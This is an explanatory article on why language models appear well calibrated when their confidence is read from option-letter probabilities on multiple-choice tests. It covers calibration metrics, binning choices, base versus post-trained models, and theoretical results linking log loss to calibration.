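# Why language models look well calibrated when they answer multiple-choice questions by letter

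## How a probability is read from an option letter and what calibration means

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a multiple-choice question with lettered options, it assigns each letter a probability of coming next. Researchers can compare those probabilities with the answer key. They call the model well calibrated if it is right on about 70% of the questions where it gave its chosen letter a 70% probability, on about 90% where it gave 90%, and so on. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, found that large models come close to this standard on many lettered tests. They hoped to use the result "as a way to bootstrap towards self-knowledge", meaning models that can tell what they know from what they don't. Whether the result can support that goal depends partly on how researchers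 measure the probabilities and how closely they match the model's accuracy.

### Tokens, logits and prompts

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position in a text the network computes one score for every token in the vocabulary. The score is a real number and its name is a logit. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one. For a token *t* with logit *z<sub>t</sub>*,

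$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is the next-token distribution. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, work through a toy case with four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Only the differences between logits matter; adding 5 to all four would change nothing. To write text, the program picks a token from the distribution, appends it and starts again. Reading a confidence from an option letter needs none of the writing, just the distribution at one position.

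Developers first train the network to predict the next token in a large body of text, mostly from the web, which produces a base model. They usually then train it on instructions with suitable responses, and after that on people's preferences between pairs of responses. A model with this further training is called post-trained (many papers say "aligned"). The chatbots that most people use are post-trained, but much of the best-known evidence on calibration concerns base models.

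A prompt is the text a user or researcher gives the model. A few-shot prompt shows some solved examples before the question, and a zero-shot prompt shows none. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the examples seem to help mainly by showing the task and the format of the answer; even examples with wrong answers can improve results. Base models need this help more than chatbots do. Next-token training doesn't require a model to follow a quiz question with a letter, and He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, found that without examples base models often put little probability on any of the letters.

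### Reading a confidence from a letter

Take a question in the usual layout:

> Which planet takes the least time to orbit the Sun?
> A. Mercury
> B. Venus
> C. Mars
> D. Jupiter
> Answer:

The prompt stops after "Answer:". The researcher runs the model once and looks up "A", "B", "C" and "D" in the next-token distribution. The most probable letter counts as the model's answer, and its probability serves as the model's confidence in that answer. Suppose the numbers come out like this:

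| Next token | Raw letter probability | Rescaled over the four letters |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.075 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.025 |
| all other tokens | 0.60 | – |

The probabilities of the four letters sum to 0.40, and dividing each by 0.40 gives the right-hand column. The highest value in that column, 0.75, is the normalized confidence. Applying softmax to the four letters' logits alone gives the same values, because the sum over the full vocabulary cancels in the division. "A" is still five times as probable as "B" after normalization.

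The model's confidence in "A" can be given as 30% or 75%. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, observe that both versions commonly go by the same name although they "answer different questions". The raw 0.30 is the chance that the text continues with the token "A". It depends both on the model's preference among the options and on whether a letter comes next at all. Some of the 0.60 that falls outside the four letters might be on a line break or "The", and some might be on "Mercury", which is the right answer in another form. The normalized 0.75 is the chance of "A" given that one of the four letters comes next. It doesn't depend on how likely a letter is, so it would still be 0.75 if all four raw probabilities were a hundred times smaller. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's tests, the choice between the two versions changed the usual measure of calibration error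 by 0.149 on average.

Vocabularies commonly have separate tokens for "D" and for "D" with a space in front of it (numbers 35 and 423 in Llama 3.1), so researchers have to decide which one to read as the letter. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two readings on 15 models and found some papers using each. On MMLU, a widely used set of questions from 57 fields, reading the letter together with its space cut the calibration error of one model, Gemma 3 4B, by about three quarters. Either reading requires the logits, which companies often withhold for their commercial models. This is one reason studies of those models tend to rely on stated confidence, a figure the model writes when asked.

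### Calibration and its error

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition. A model has perfect calibration if, for every confidence level *p*,

$$P(\text{answer is correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

If a model is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with confidence 0.8 should be right. Calibration describes a set of answers, so a single answer can't be calibrated. Neural networks are not automatically calibrated. The modern image classifiers that Guo and colleagues tested were typically overconfident, though they were more accurate than older networks.

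To check calibration on real data, researchers group answers with similar confidence into bins. A reliability diagram plots each bin's average confidence on the horizontal axis against its accuracy on the vertical axis. If a model is perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. The diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may come from only a few questions.

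The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. With *N* answers in total and *n<sub>b</sub>* of them in bin *b*,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here is an invented example with 100 answers to four-option questions. The bins start at 0.25 because the most probable of four options always has a probability of at least 0.25 after rescaling.

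| Confidence range | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25–0.50 | 20 | 0.40 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 0.50–0.75 | 30 | 0.60 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.75–1.00 | 50 | 0.90 | 42 | 0.84 | 0.06 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.07. On average, confidence differs from accuracy by seven percentage points.

An ECE means little without its binning scheme. If all 100 answers go into a single bin, average confidence is 0.71, accuracy is 0.70, and the ECE drops to 0.01, because underconfidence in the middle cancels overconfidence at the two ends. Very fine bins make the ECE too high. Ten answers at a perfectly calibrated 0.7 will include exactly seven correct ones only about 27% of the time, and every chance deviation from seven adds to the ECE because the formula takes absolute values.

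Two binning schemes are common. Equal-width bins divide the confidence scale into equal intervals, as Guo and colleagues do. Equal-count bins each hold the same number of answers, as in Kadavath and colleagues, who use ten bins. Some equal-width bins can end up nearly empty. Equal-count bins avoid this but cluster where the model's confidences do, which is near 1 for a strong model on an easy test. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that binned ECE can overstate the true error and that equal-count bins generally bias it less. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), which studied confidence on a 0-to-100 scale, switching schemes changed the ECE on MMLU by up to 0.037, which is half the error in the invented case.

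Charts also differ in which probabilities they include. A top-option chart takes one point from the planet question, the 0.75 on "A". An all-option chart takes four: 0.75, which turned out correct, and 0.15, 0.075 and 0.025, which did not. Kadavath and colleagues draw their charts from all options but compute ECE from the top option only, and they note that this makes the ECE larger than it would otherwise be. All-option charts are the more forgiving kind in another way too. After rescaling, the four probabilities average 0.25 on every question, and exactly one option in four is correct, so overall confidence matches overall accuracy before the model has shown any skill. Miscalibration can still appear in particular bins, but blanket overconfidence of the sort that a top-option chart would catch has to show up as a tilt in the curve. (A stricter variant, class-wise calibration, checks each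 letter separately, asking for instance whether "B" is correct 15% of the time when it gets 0.15. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) sets out the distinction.)

### A guesser with perfect calibration

A program can be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about the questions. Suppose it gives each letter a probability of 0.25 on every four-option question and picks one at random. Its confidence is always 25% and it is right 25% of the time, so all its answers fall at one point on the diagonal of a reliability diagram. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, apart from sampling error.

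*The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of assigning confidence to the answers of a model that is right half the time. One method assigns 0.5 to every answer. Another assigns 0.75 to every correct answer and 0.25 to every wrong one, so it would be much more useful for deciding which answers to trust. Yet the first method gets an ECE of 0, the best possible score, while the second gets 0.25.

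The guesser lacks discrimination, the ability of a confidence score to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. You draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random and bet that the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets you would win, counting each tie as half a win. It is 0.5 for the guesser, whose bets are all ties, and 1 for the superb guide. For the 100 answers in the table above, it is about 0.72 if answers in the same bin count as ties.

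AUROC looks only at the order of the confidences. Halve every confidence in that table and the AUROC stays at 0.72, while the ECE over the same three groups leaps from 0.07 to 0.345. A signal can thus be excellent on one measure and poor on the other. (Rescaling over the option letters is a different operation from halving everything. The divisor changes from question to question, so it can reorder the answers and alter the AUROC as well.)

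The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the average squared distance between the confidence *p<sub>i</sub>* and the outcome *y<sub>i</sub>*, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and there are no bins to choose. Suppose an answer has a true chance *q* of being right and gets confidence *p*. Its expected score is then

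$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so the expected score is always best when the model's confidence matches its chance of being right. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. The second term doesn't depend on *p*, and it shrinks as *q* approaches 0 or 1. To get a low score, a model therefore has to sort its answers into those almost certain to be right and those almost certain to be wrong, as well as give them accurate probabilities. The guesser scores 0 on the first term and 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 on the second.

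ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, use exactly this figure as a baseline for the stated confidence of 15 recent models on 200 four-option questions. Five of the models scored worse than 0.1875, in spite of reasonable accuracy. They would have done better on this measure by guessing and admitting it. Comparing Brier scores across tests of different difficulty is riskier, though. The 100 answers in the table score about 0.181, barely ahead of the guesser, although they are right 70% of the time and their confidences carry real information.

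We therefore still need to find out what produces good calibration on lettered questions and what it shows about the model's knowledge of its own knowledge. Training on text might teach a model to match its probabilities to frequencies, but the fixed list of options and the rescaling over that list might also produce much of the calibration. On the second question, Kadavath and colleagues raise a doubt about a related experiment, in which they trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. Such a model might be learning "how hard is this question in general?" and nothing about itself. Similarly, the 0.75 on "A" might reflect whether this particular model knows about Mercury, or only how easy the question looks next to its four options.

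## What calibration tests of pretrained models found

Early tests of language models on multiple-choice questions, in 2020, found poor calibration. Good results began to appear in about 2022, and it's now common to call base models "reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tasks", as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) does. Models improved between 2020 and 2022, but researchers also changed how they posed the questions and scored the answers, so better models are probably not the whole explanation.

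### Poor calibration in 2020

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, asked whether large language models' probabilities were well calibrated on question answering, and answered with "a relatively emphatic no". The main models they tested were T5, which Google had trained to fill gaps in web text, and UnifiedQA, a copy of T5 trained further on question-answering datasets. The prompts listed the options with letters in front, but the researchers measured the probability of each option's full text rather than its letter. They multiplied the probabilities of the text's tokens, then rescaled the results to sum to one over the options.

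The table gives their results on a mixture of reading, science and social-reasoning tests and on questions from MMLU. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a network, and their count is the usual measure of its size.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy, mixed tests | ECE, mixed tests | Accuracy, MMLU | ECE, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 3 billion | 0.313 | 0.231 | 0.268 | 0.248 |
| T5 | 11 billion | 0.359 | 0.206 | 0.274 | 0.235 |
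| UnifiedQA | 3 billion | 0.769 | 0.095 | 0.437 | 0.222 |
| UnifiedQA | 11 billion | 0.816 | 0.067 | 0.479 | 0.175 |

On MMLU, T5 did barely better than random guessing. A calibrated model with that accuracy would put about a quarter of its probability on each option, but most of the confidences Jiang and colleagues recorded were close to 0 or 1. On a question about which process produces oxygen and sugar, "respiration" got a probability that rounded to 1.00 and "photosynthesis" got 0.00. GPT-2, the only ordinary next-token model in the study, had an ECE of 0.244 on the mixed tests. These figures are also somewhat lenient because the researchers binned all the options, not just the top one.

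Further training and temperature scaling corrected much of the miscalibration. Training that pushed the right option's score above the others cut the smaller UnifiedQA's ECE on MMLU from 0.222 to 0.144, and temperature scaling then cut it to 0.075. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one constant, the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. Both methods need questions with known answers, so the results are little evidence of whether a model is calibrated straight after pretraining.

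GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model at 175 billion parameters, was also poorly calibrated in a 2020 test that did use the letters. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, the paper that introduced MMLU, compared GPT-3's average confidence with its accuracy in each of the 57 subjects. Without solved examples in the prompt, the two differed by as much as 24 percentage points in some subjects, and confidence was only weakly related to accuracy. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard error of the accuracy is about 5 points even in a subject with 100 questions, the fewest in the test. Adding up to five examples raised overall accuracy from about 37.7% to 43.9% but improved calibration only somewhat.

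So a list of lettered options doesn't guarantee good calibration.

### The lettered format of Kadavath and colleagues

Two years later Kadavath and colleagues got much better results from smaller models. They took their cue from the developers of Gopher, a DeepMind model, who had briefly checked its calibration on MMLU and found it promising. After trying a variety of formats, Kadavath and colleagues adopted a layout that the Gopher team had also used. The planet question would look like this:

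> Question: Which planet takes the least time to orbit the Sun?
> Choices:
> (A) Mercury
> (B) Venus
> (C) Mars
> (D) Jupiter
> Answer:

The researchers tested four base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, each trained on 850 billion tokens. They used every multiple-choice task in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests contributed by many research groups. They also used questions from MMLU, TruthfulQA (whose questions invite popular misconceptions), QuALITY (which asks about long passages) and LogiQA (which tests logical reasoning).

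Their charts cover all options, and in a four-option test three quarters of the plotted probabilities are for wrong options. Many of the points therefore show how well the model rules options out. Their top-option ECE is the better guide to how far to trust the answer the model picks.

The largest model's calibration curves ran close to the diagonal on BIG-Bench and on the other four tests. LogiQA was hard for the models, but the large ones were still well calibrated on it. Larger models had tended to do worse on TruthfulQA, but this effect disappeared when they could see the answer options. In almost all cases, calibration improved with model size. It was typically good without solved examples and better with five.

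Kadavath and colleagues drew the examples from the test itself, at random from the same subtask as the question for BIG-Bench and from the whole test regardless of subject for MMLU. A model given five such examples has seen the style of the questions and perhaps how hard they are, which is more help than it would get with an unfamiliar kind of question. Some of the benefit may also come from showing a base model that it should reply with a letter.

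Other researchers have found that adding examples to the prompt can fail to improve calibration or make it worse. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (2023) found that eight examples raised the ECE of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 0.125 to 0.222 on one dataset and lowered it from 0.102 to 0.053 on another. *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022) found that when GPT-3 gave free-text answers, going from 2 examples to 64 raised accuracy by 5.8 points but worsened calibration.

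Since larger models were both more accurate and better calibrated, one might expect the tasks with the highest accuracy to have the best calibration. Kadavath and colleagues plotted ECE against accuracy for every BIG-Bench task, with accuracy rescaled so that guessing counts as zero, and found no noticeable correlation. This is less odd than it sounds. A model that spreads its probability evenly on a task it can't do will be calibrated there, just like the guesser. (Small tasks also have noisy ECEs, which could hide a weak relation.)

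### Why GPT-3 and the later models came out differently

Size can't explain why Kadavath and colleagues found better calibration, because GPT-3 had more than three times as many parameters as their largest model. The training text and prompt were also different. Differences in measurement may explain part of the disagreement too. The MMLU researchers checked each subject separately, while Kadavath and colleagues drew one curve for all of MMLU, and pooling subjects can hide errors.

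A model can be well calibrated on a broad test but poorly calibrated on the subject a particular user cares about. Suppose a model gives 60% confidence to 100 answers on law, of which 45 are right, and to 100 answers on psychology, of which 75 are right. It's off by 15 points in each subject, but across both subjects 120 of 200 answers are right, which is exactly 60%.

### Two reasons why the format matters

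Kadavath and colleagues consider it crucial that the prompt lists the options before the model chooses. Without the list, a model may divide its probability among several wordings of the same correct answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". The probability of any one wording then understates the model's total probability for that answer. When the options are listed, the model only has to choose a letter.

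Their other reason is that each lettered option corresponds to a single token. If the model has to write out an answer in full, the answer's probability is the product of several token probabilities and depends on length and phrasing as well as content.

Kadavath and colleagues supported this with a comparison. BIG-Bench's default layout also lists the options, each after the word "choice:", but it has no letters, and the model must write out the whole answer. Calibration was poorer in this layout. Since both layouts show the options, the comparison is evidence that letters help, but not direct evidence that seeing the options helps. For the second claim, they give a plausible argument but no test.

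Even when the prompt lists the options, an option's wording can affect its probability if researchers score the full text. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a question about how to describe a person who had practised for months for a driving exam. Rewording the correct option from "devoted" to "dedicated" raised its probability from 0.04 to 0.94. Calibration improved when they added up the probabilities of several paraphrases of each option. Scoring only the letter avoids this problem because "(C)" has no synonyms.

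### GPT-4 before and after post-training

In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI binned the probabilities that the GPT-4 base model gave to A, B, C and D on a subset of MMLU, and plotted the accuracy in each bin. The points lie almost on the diagonal, where accuracy equals probability, and the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.007. In the same chart for the post-trained model, the ECE is 0.074, about ten times as high.

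An average gap of less than one percentage point is remarkable, but it isn't directly comparable with figures for the top option alone, because OpenAI's bins include all four options. Overall confidence then always equals overall accuracy, so if a model's top options are overconfident by 10 points on average, the other three must be underconfident by a combined 10 points. Spread over four options, those 20 points make an average gap of 5, half the gap for the top option alone. If OpenAI computed its ECE from the bins in the chart, the top-option equivalents might be near 0.014 and 0.15, and the base model would still be very well calibrated.

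Post-training doesn't seem to have made GPT-4 less knowledgeable. On the multiple-choice questions in a separate set of professional and academic exams, OpenAI found that the base and post-trained models did equally well on average. The relation between the model's probabilities and its accuracy changed even though accuracy on such questions stayed about the same. OpenAI didn't disclose the model's size or training details, and the chart's caption doesn't identify the subset of MMLU, so outsiders have little information for investigating the change.

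*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports a related result that uses only the top option. On practice material for the US medical licensing exams, answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, was right only 55% of the time at a similar confidence. The researchers suggest that calibration may improve with scale, though a comparison of two commercial models can't separate the effect of size from that of differences in training.

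### Later tests on open-weight models

Several groups have since run similar tests on open-weight models, which anyone can download. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) extended OpenAI's letter test to models from five providers, including six base models from Meta, Mistral, Google and Alibaba's Qwen team. The prompt had three solved examples. The questions came from four sets: MMLU; ARC-Challenge, a school-science test; a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems; and GPQA, a set of expert science questions meant to be hard to look up.

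In most model families, the base version was better calibrated than the post-trained one. Calibration, measured by ECE, was substantially worse on the word problems and GPQA than on MMLU, where many questions ask for a fact. Müller and colleagues suggest that letter probabilities capture uncertainty about recalling facts but become unreliable when uncertainty builds up over several steps of reasoning.

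This might happen in base models because the letter comes straight after the question, leaving no room to write out intermediate steps. If a model can't do the arithmetic in one go, it would need to put roughly 25% on each option to stay calibrated, and its probabilities evidently don't get close enough to that, or don't do so reliably enough. I would put less weight on the GPQA result than on the word problems.

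GPQA has only a few hundred questions, while MMLU's test set has about 14,000. Chance deviations inflate expected calibration error (ECE) more when a test has fewer questions.

The prompt also suited the base models poorly. Müller and colleagues tried four layouts and kept the one that worked best on average across all types of model. With that layout, the base models put only 24% of their probability on the letters, compared with 59% in a plainer layout. The base version of Gemma 3 27B had no letter among its 20 most probable tokens on any of the 25,316 questions until the researchers restricted its output to the four letters. A layout chosen for base models might have given them better results.

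Other tests agree on the general picture:

- *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares base and post-trained versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. The post-trained versions were more accurate and the base versions better calibrated.
- In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025), the base version of Gemma 3 12B has an ECE of about 0.044 on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions.
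- *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) reports that the probabilities of the options were highly calibrated for most of the open models tested. The striking exceptions were post-trained versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

The effect of size is less settled. The larger T5 and UnifiedQA models were better calibrated than the smaller ones, and Kadavath and colleagues later found a similar pattern. In *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2023) dispute that larger models are better calibrated as a general rule. They varied model size, the amount of data and other factors, and found that confidence kept rising during training whether or not the predictions were right. However, they were training the models on particular tasks, which can make a model overconfident even if it wasn't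 after pretraining.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that even base models with a billion parameters or fewer are well calibrated when researchers group their free-text answers by meaning, and that size makes little difference. The size trend on lettered questions may therefore arise partly because small models have trouble connecting a letter with the option beside it. The three smaller GPT-3 models, with up to 13 billion parameters, scored about 25% on MMLU, as expected of models that can't use the format at all.

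### Knowledge and format

A reliability diagram doesn't show how a model arrived at its confidence. In the planet question, a model might be able to rule out Mars and Jupiter but have no idea whether Mercury or Venus orbits faster. It gives each 50%, and on questions like this it's right half the time, so it's perfectly calibrated on them. The list of options contributes a good deal to that calibration, because without it the model might not have thought of either planet.

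A model can also look well calibrated because it has memorized test questions. MMLU's questions come from freely available online sources, so a base model's training data may have included some of them with their answers. The model would give those answers a probability near 1 and be right, which would put them on the diagonal of the calibration chart. OpenAI found that parts of BIG-Bench had got into GPT-4's training data and left that test out of its reported results.

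The comparison between the two BIG-Bench layouts is the clearest sign that format matters, since the same model's calibration changed with the layout. But it doesn't show how much of the good calibration in the lettered layout comes from the model's knowledge and how much from the layout. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they write that, to be calibrated on such questions, a model "only needs to determine the relative weight for several concrete options".

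## Why next-word training should make letter probabilities calibrated

During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the token that actually follows in the text had probability *P*, the penalty is −ln *P*. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.105 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.303 nats. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the average penalty, which is called log loss or cross-entropy.

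Calibration isn't part of the next-word training objective, but a miscalibrated model has a higher loss than necessary. Several groups of theorists think this is why base models are calibrated.

### What miscalibration costs

Suppose a model gives its top letter a probability of 0.7 on a large group of questions, and that letter is right on only 60% of them. With confidence *p* and a true chance *q* of being right, the expected loss on whether the top letter comes next is

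$$L(p) = -q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

The derivative, −*q*/*p* + (1−*q*)/(1−*p*), is zero only when *p* equals *q*, and the loss is lowest there. Log loss is therefore proper, like the Brier score. For the overconfident model,

$$L(0.7) = -0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 = 0.214 + 0.482 = 0.696$$

$$L(0.6) = -0.6\ln 0.6 - 0.4\ln 0.4 = 0.306 + 0.367 = 0.673$$

Lowering the confidence from 0.7 to 0.6 reduces the average loss by about 0.023 nats per question. Over 100 questions, the loss rises by 0.154 nats on each of the 60 the model gets right and falls by 0.288 nats on each of the 40 it gets wrong, because the other letters now share a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.3. The reduction is the same however many other letters there are, as long as their probabilities all grow in proportion.

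The benefit of correcting a probability shrinks quickly as the error gets smaller. If a model gives its answers a 62% probability and is right 60% of the time, correcting the probability to 60% would lower its loss by only 0.0008 nats per question. Correcting it from 70% would lower the loss about 27 times as much, though the error is only five times as large.

### Calibration in a model that is far from perfect

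*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gives a short version of the argument. Minimizing log loss is the same as minimizing the distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the model's distribution and that of the data. So the model learns the frequencies in its training data, and if those data represent the task, its confidence will be calibrated.

No real model fully learns the true frequencies, and one that learns them only partly may not be calibrated. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example using logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the data. The outcome is always "no" when the input is below −1, always "yes" when it is above 1, and equally likely to be either in between. The best-fitting curve rises throughout the middle range, so it gives varying probabilities where the true probability is always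 0.5. Predicting 0.5 for every input would be perfectly calibrated, but logistic regression doesn't choose that because the S-shaped curve has a lower loss.

What goes wrong here is that the method can't make an obvious repair. Someone who saw only the curve's outputs could replace all the middle values with 0.5 and lower the loss further, but the result would no longer be an S-curve. Błasiok and colleagues turn this observation into a general condition, which they call local optimality. Take a predictor *f* of yes-or-no outcomes and a strictly proper loss ℓ, meaning one that is lowest at the true probability and nowhere else. Then *f* is perfectly calibrated if and only if, for every function κ that replaces one confidence with another,

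$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(y, f(x))] \le \mathbb{E}[\ell(y, \kappa(f(x)))]$$

To prove this, suppose answers with confidence 0.7 are right 60% of the time. Then a κ that maps 0.7 to 0.6 lowers the loss. If every confidence already matches its accuracy, no κ can lower the loss. A calibrated predictor may still be far from the best possible one, because calibration only requires that relabelling its confidences can't reduce its loss.

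They also prove a version for predictors that are only nearly optimal. Let *G* be the most log loss that a gradual adjustment of the logit could save, and let *c* be a smoothed measure of calibration error (not the ECE). Then 2*c*² ≤ *G* ≤ 4*c*. If no such adjustment saves more than 0.005 nats, *c* is at most 0.05. Because *c* is squared in the first inequality, a predictor can be noticeably miscalibrated even when adjusting it would save little log loss, as in the 62% example.

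### Theorem 7 and a single letter

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, by Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple, extends the result to language models. A function *B* sorts every possible answer to a question into classes, and the model's confidence is the total probability of its most probable class. A correction multiplies the probability of every answer in that class by *e*<sup>τ</sup>, where τ depends on the confidence and lies between −1 and 1, and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one.

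Write *p<sub>x</sub>* for the model's distribution over answers to question *x*, *p<sub>x</sub>* ⋆ *w<sub>x</sub>* for the distribution after a correction *w*, and *W<sub>B</sub>* for the set of all such corrections. Let *D* be the distribution of questions *x* with their reference answers *y*, and let ℓ be log loss. Theorem 7 states that for any model, any *B* and any *D*, the model's confidence in its top class is perfectly calibrated on *D* if and only if

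$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}[\ell(y, p_x)] \le \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}[\ell(y, p_x \star w_x)] \quad \text{for every } w \in W_B$$

A model's confidence in its top answer matches its accuracy exactly when no rule for raising or lowering that confidence, based only on how high it is, would reduce the loss.

When the answer is one letter, each class holds a single token, and the correction amounts to adding τ to the top letter's logit. A letter with probability *p* ends up with

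$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\tau}}{1 - p + p\,e^{\tau}}$$

Going from 0.7 to 0.6 takes a τ of about −0.44. On questions where the model has confidence *p* and is right with frequency *q*, the correction changes the expected loss by

$$\ln(1 - p + p\,e^{\tau}) - q\tau$$

The proof of the theorem for one letter uses the slope of this expression at τ = 0, which is *p* − *q*, the confidence minus the accuracy. If the two differ, a small step in the right direction lowers the loss. If they are equal, the slope is zero, and because the curve bends upward everywhere, no step lowers the loss.

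The derivation also covers free-text answers, which, unlike letters, would require the model to anticipate the meaning of an answer it hasn't written yet. But it depends on log loss, so it gives no reason to expect calibration after training with other objectives.

### The argument from hallucination

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the same kind of reasoning to explain why language models make false statements. They consider whole responses. Let *A* be the set of responses to which the model gives a probability above some threshold, let *p̂*(*A*) be their total probability under the model, and let *p*(*A*) be their share of the training distribution. Their measure of miscalibration is

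$$\delta = |\hat{p}(A) - p(A)|$$

Multiplying the probability of every response in *A* by a factor *s* and rescaling changes the loss by ln(1 − *p̂*(*A*) + *s p̂*(*A*)) − *p*(*A*) ln *s*. This is the one-letter formula with *s* in place of *e*<sup>τ</sup>. Its slope at *s* = 1 is *p̂*(*A*) − *p*(*A*), so δ is the size of the slope. If the model gives these responses 70% of its probability and they make up 60% of the text, an *s* slightly below 1 lowers the loss. A model that can approximate this adjustment, and whose training has reached a local minimum, should therefore have a small δ.

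A small δ shows only a weak kind of calibration, because δ compares two totals at a single threshold, and overconfidence in some responses can cancel underconfidence in others. Kalai and colleagues set the threshold at one divided by the number of possible wrong responses. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all plausible responses gives none of them a probability above this threshold, so *A* is empty and δ is zero, even though the model's probabilities don't distinguish correct responses from wrong ones.

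Kalai and colleagues' main result is that a base model with a small δ has to make errors on facts it can't learn from patterns. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" to every question outside a fixed list, but its output would then no longer match its training text. They therefore trace good calibration and confident-sounding falsehoods to the same training objective.

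### From the theorem to an exam

Getting from these theorems to a well-calibrated MMLU score takes several more steps, and not all of them have proofs.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Log loss is lowest when probability equals frequency | Proved |
| Confidence is calibrated exactly when no remapping of it lowers the loss | Proved |
| A small addition to the network could remap the probability of a letter | Proved |
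| Pretraining has already used up the gains that are easy to learn | Assumed, with proofs of weaker claims |
| Test questions behave like a sample of the training text | Assumed |
| The answers in that text were right | Assumed |

Błasiok and colleagues give an informal reason for the fourth step. A few extra layers could remap the network's confidence. If this remapping would noticeably improve a leading model, its developers or the training algorithm would probably have found it already.

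The relevant loss is the loss on new text. Developers trained older image classifiers on small datasets until the classifiers fit the data almost perfectly, which lowers the training loss without necessarily lowering the loss on new images. Błasiok and colleagues think this explains the overconfidence that Guo and colleagues found. Developers train language models on so much text, often using each piece only once, that the training loss stays close to the loss on new text.

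*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for idealized training, which finds the network with the lowest loss for its size. If a small network could detect miscalibration in this best network, adding roughly as many nodes as the small network has would lower the loss by at least a fixed amount. Loss can't fall below zero, so this can happen at only a limited number of sizes. For a 100-node detector and a tolerance of about 0.1, the best network could have detectable miscalibration above the tolerance at no more than 10,200 sizes. The proof doesn't cover the training algorithms developers use, which may not find the network with the lowest loss.

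In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) tested how much corrections based only on output probabilities could reduce the loss of 45 public models with 7 million to 72 billion parameters. They scored the corrections on web texts not used for fitting. A two-parameter correction to the top token's probability, much like the one for a single letter above, reduced the loss by at most 0.044% and slightly increased it on one model. More flexible corrections to the whole distribution reduced the loss by less than 0.34%.

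The two-parameter correction saved at most about 0.001 nats per token. If every top token had been as miscalibrated as the letter in the worked example, there would have been about 0.023 nats per token to save. This is good evidence that pretraining leaves few easy gains on ordinary text, but it isn't conclusive, because an untried correction might have saved more.

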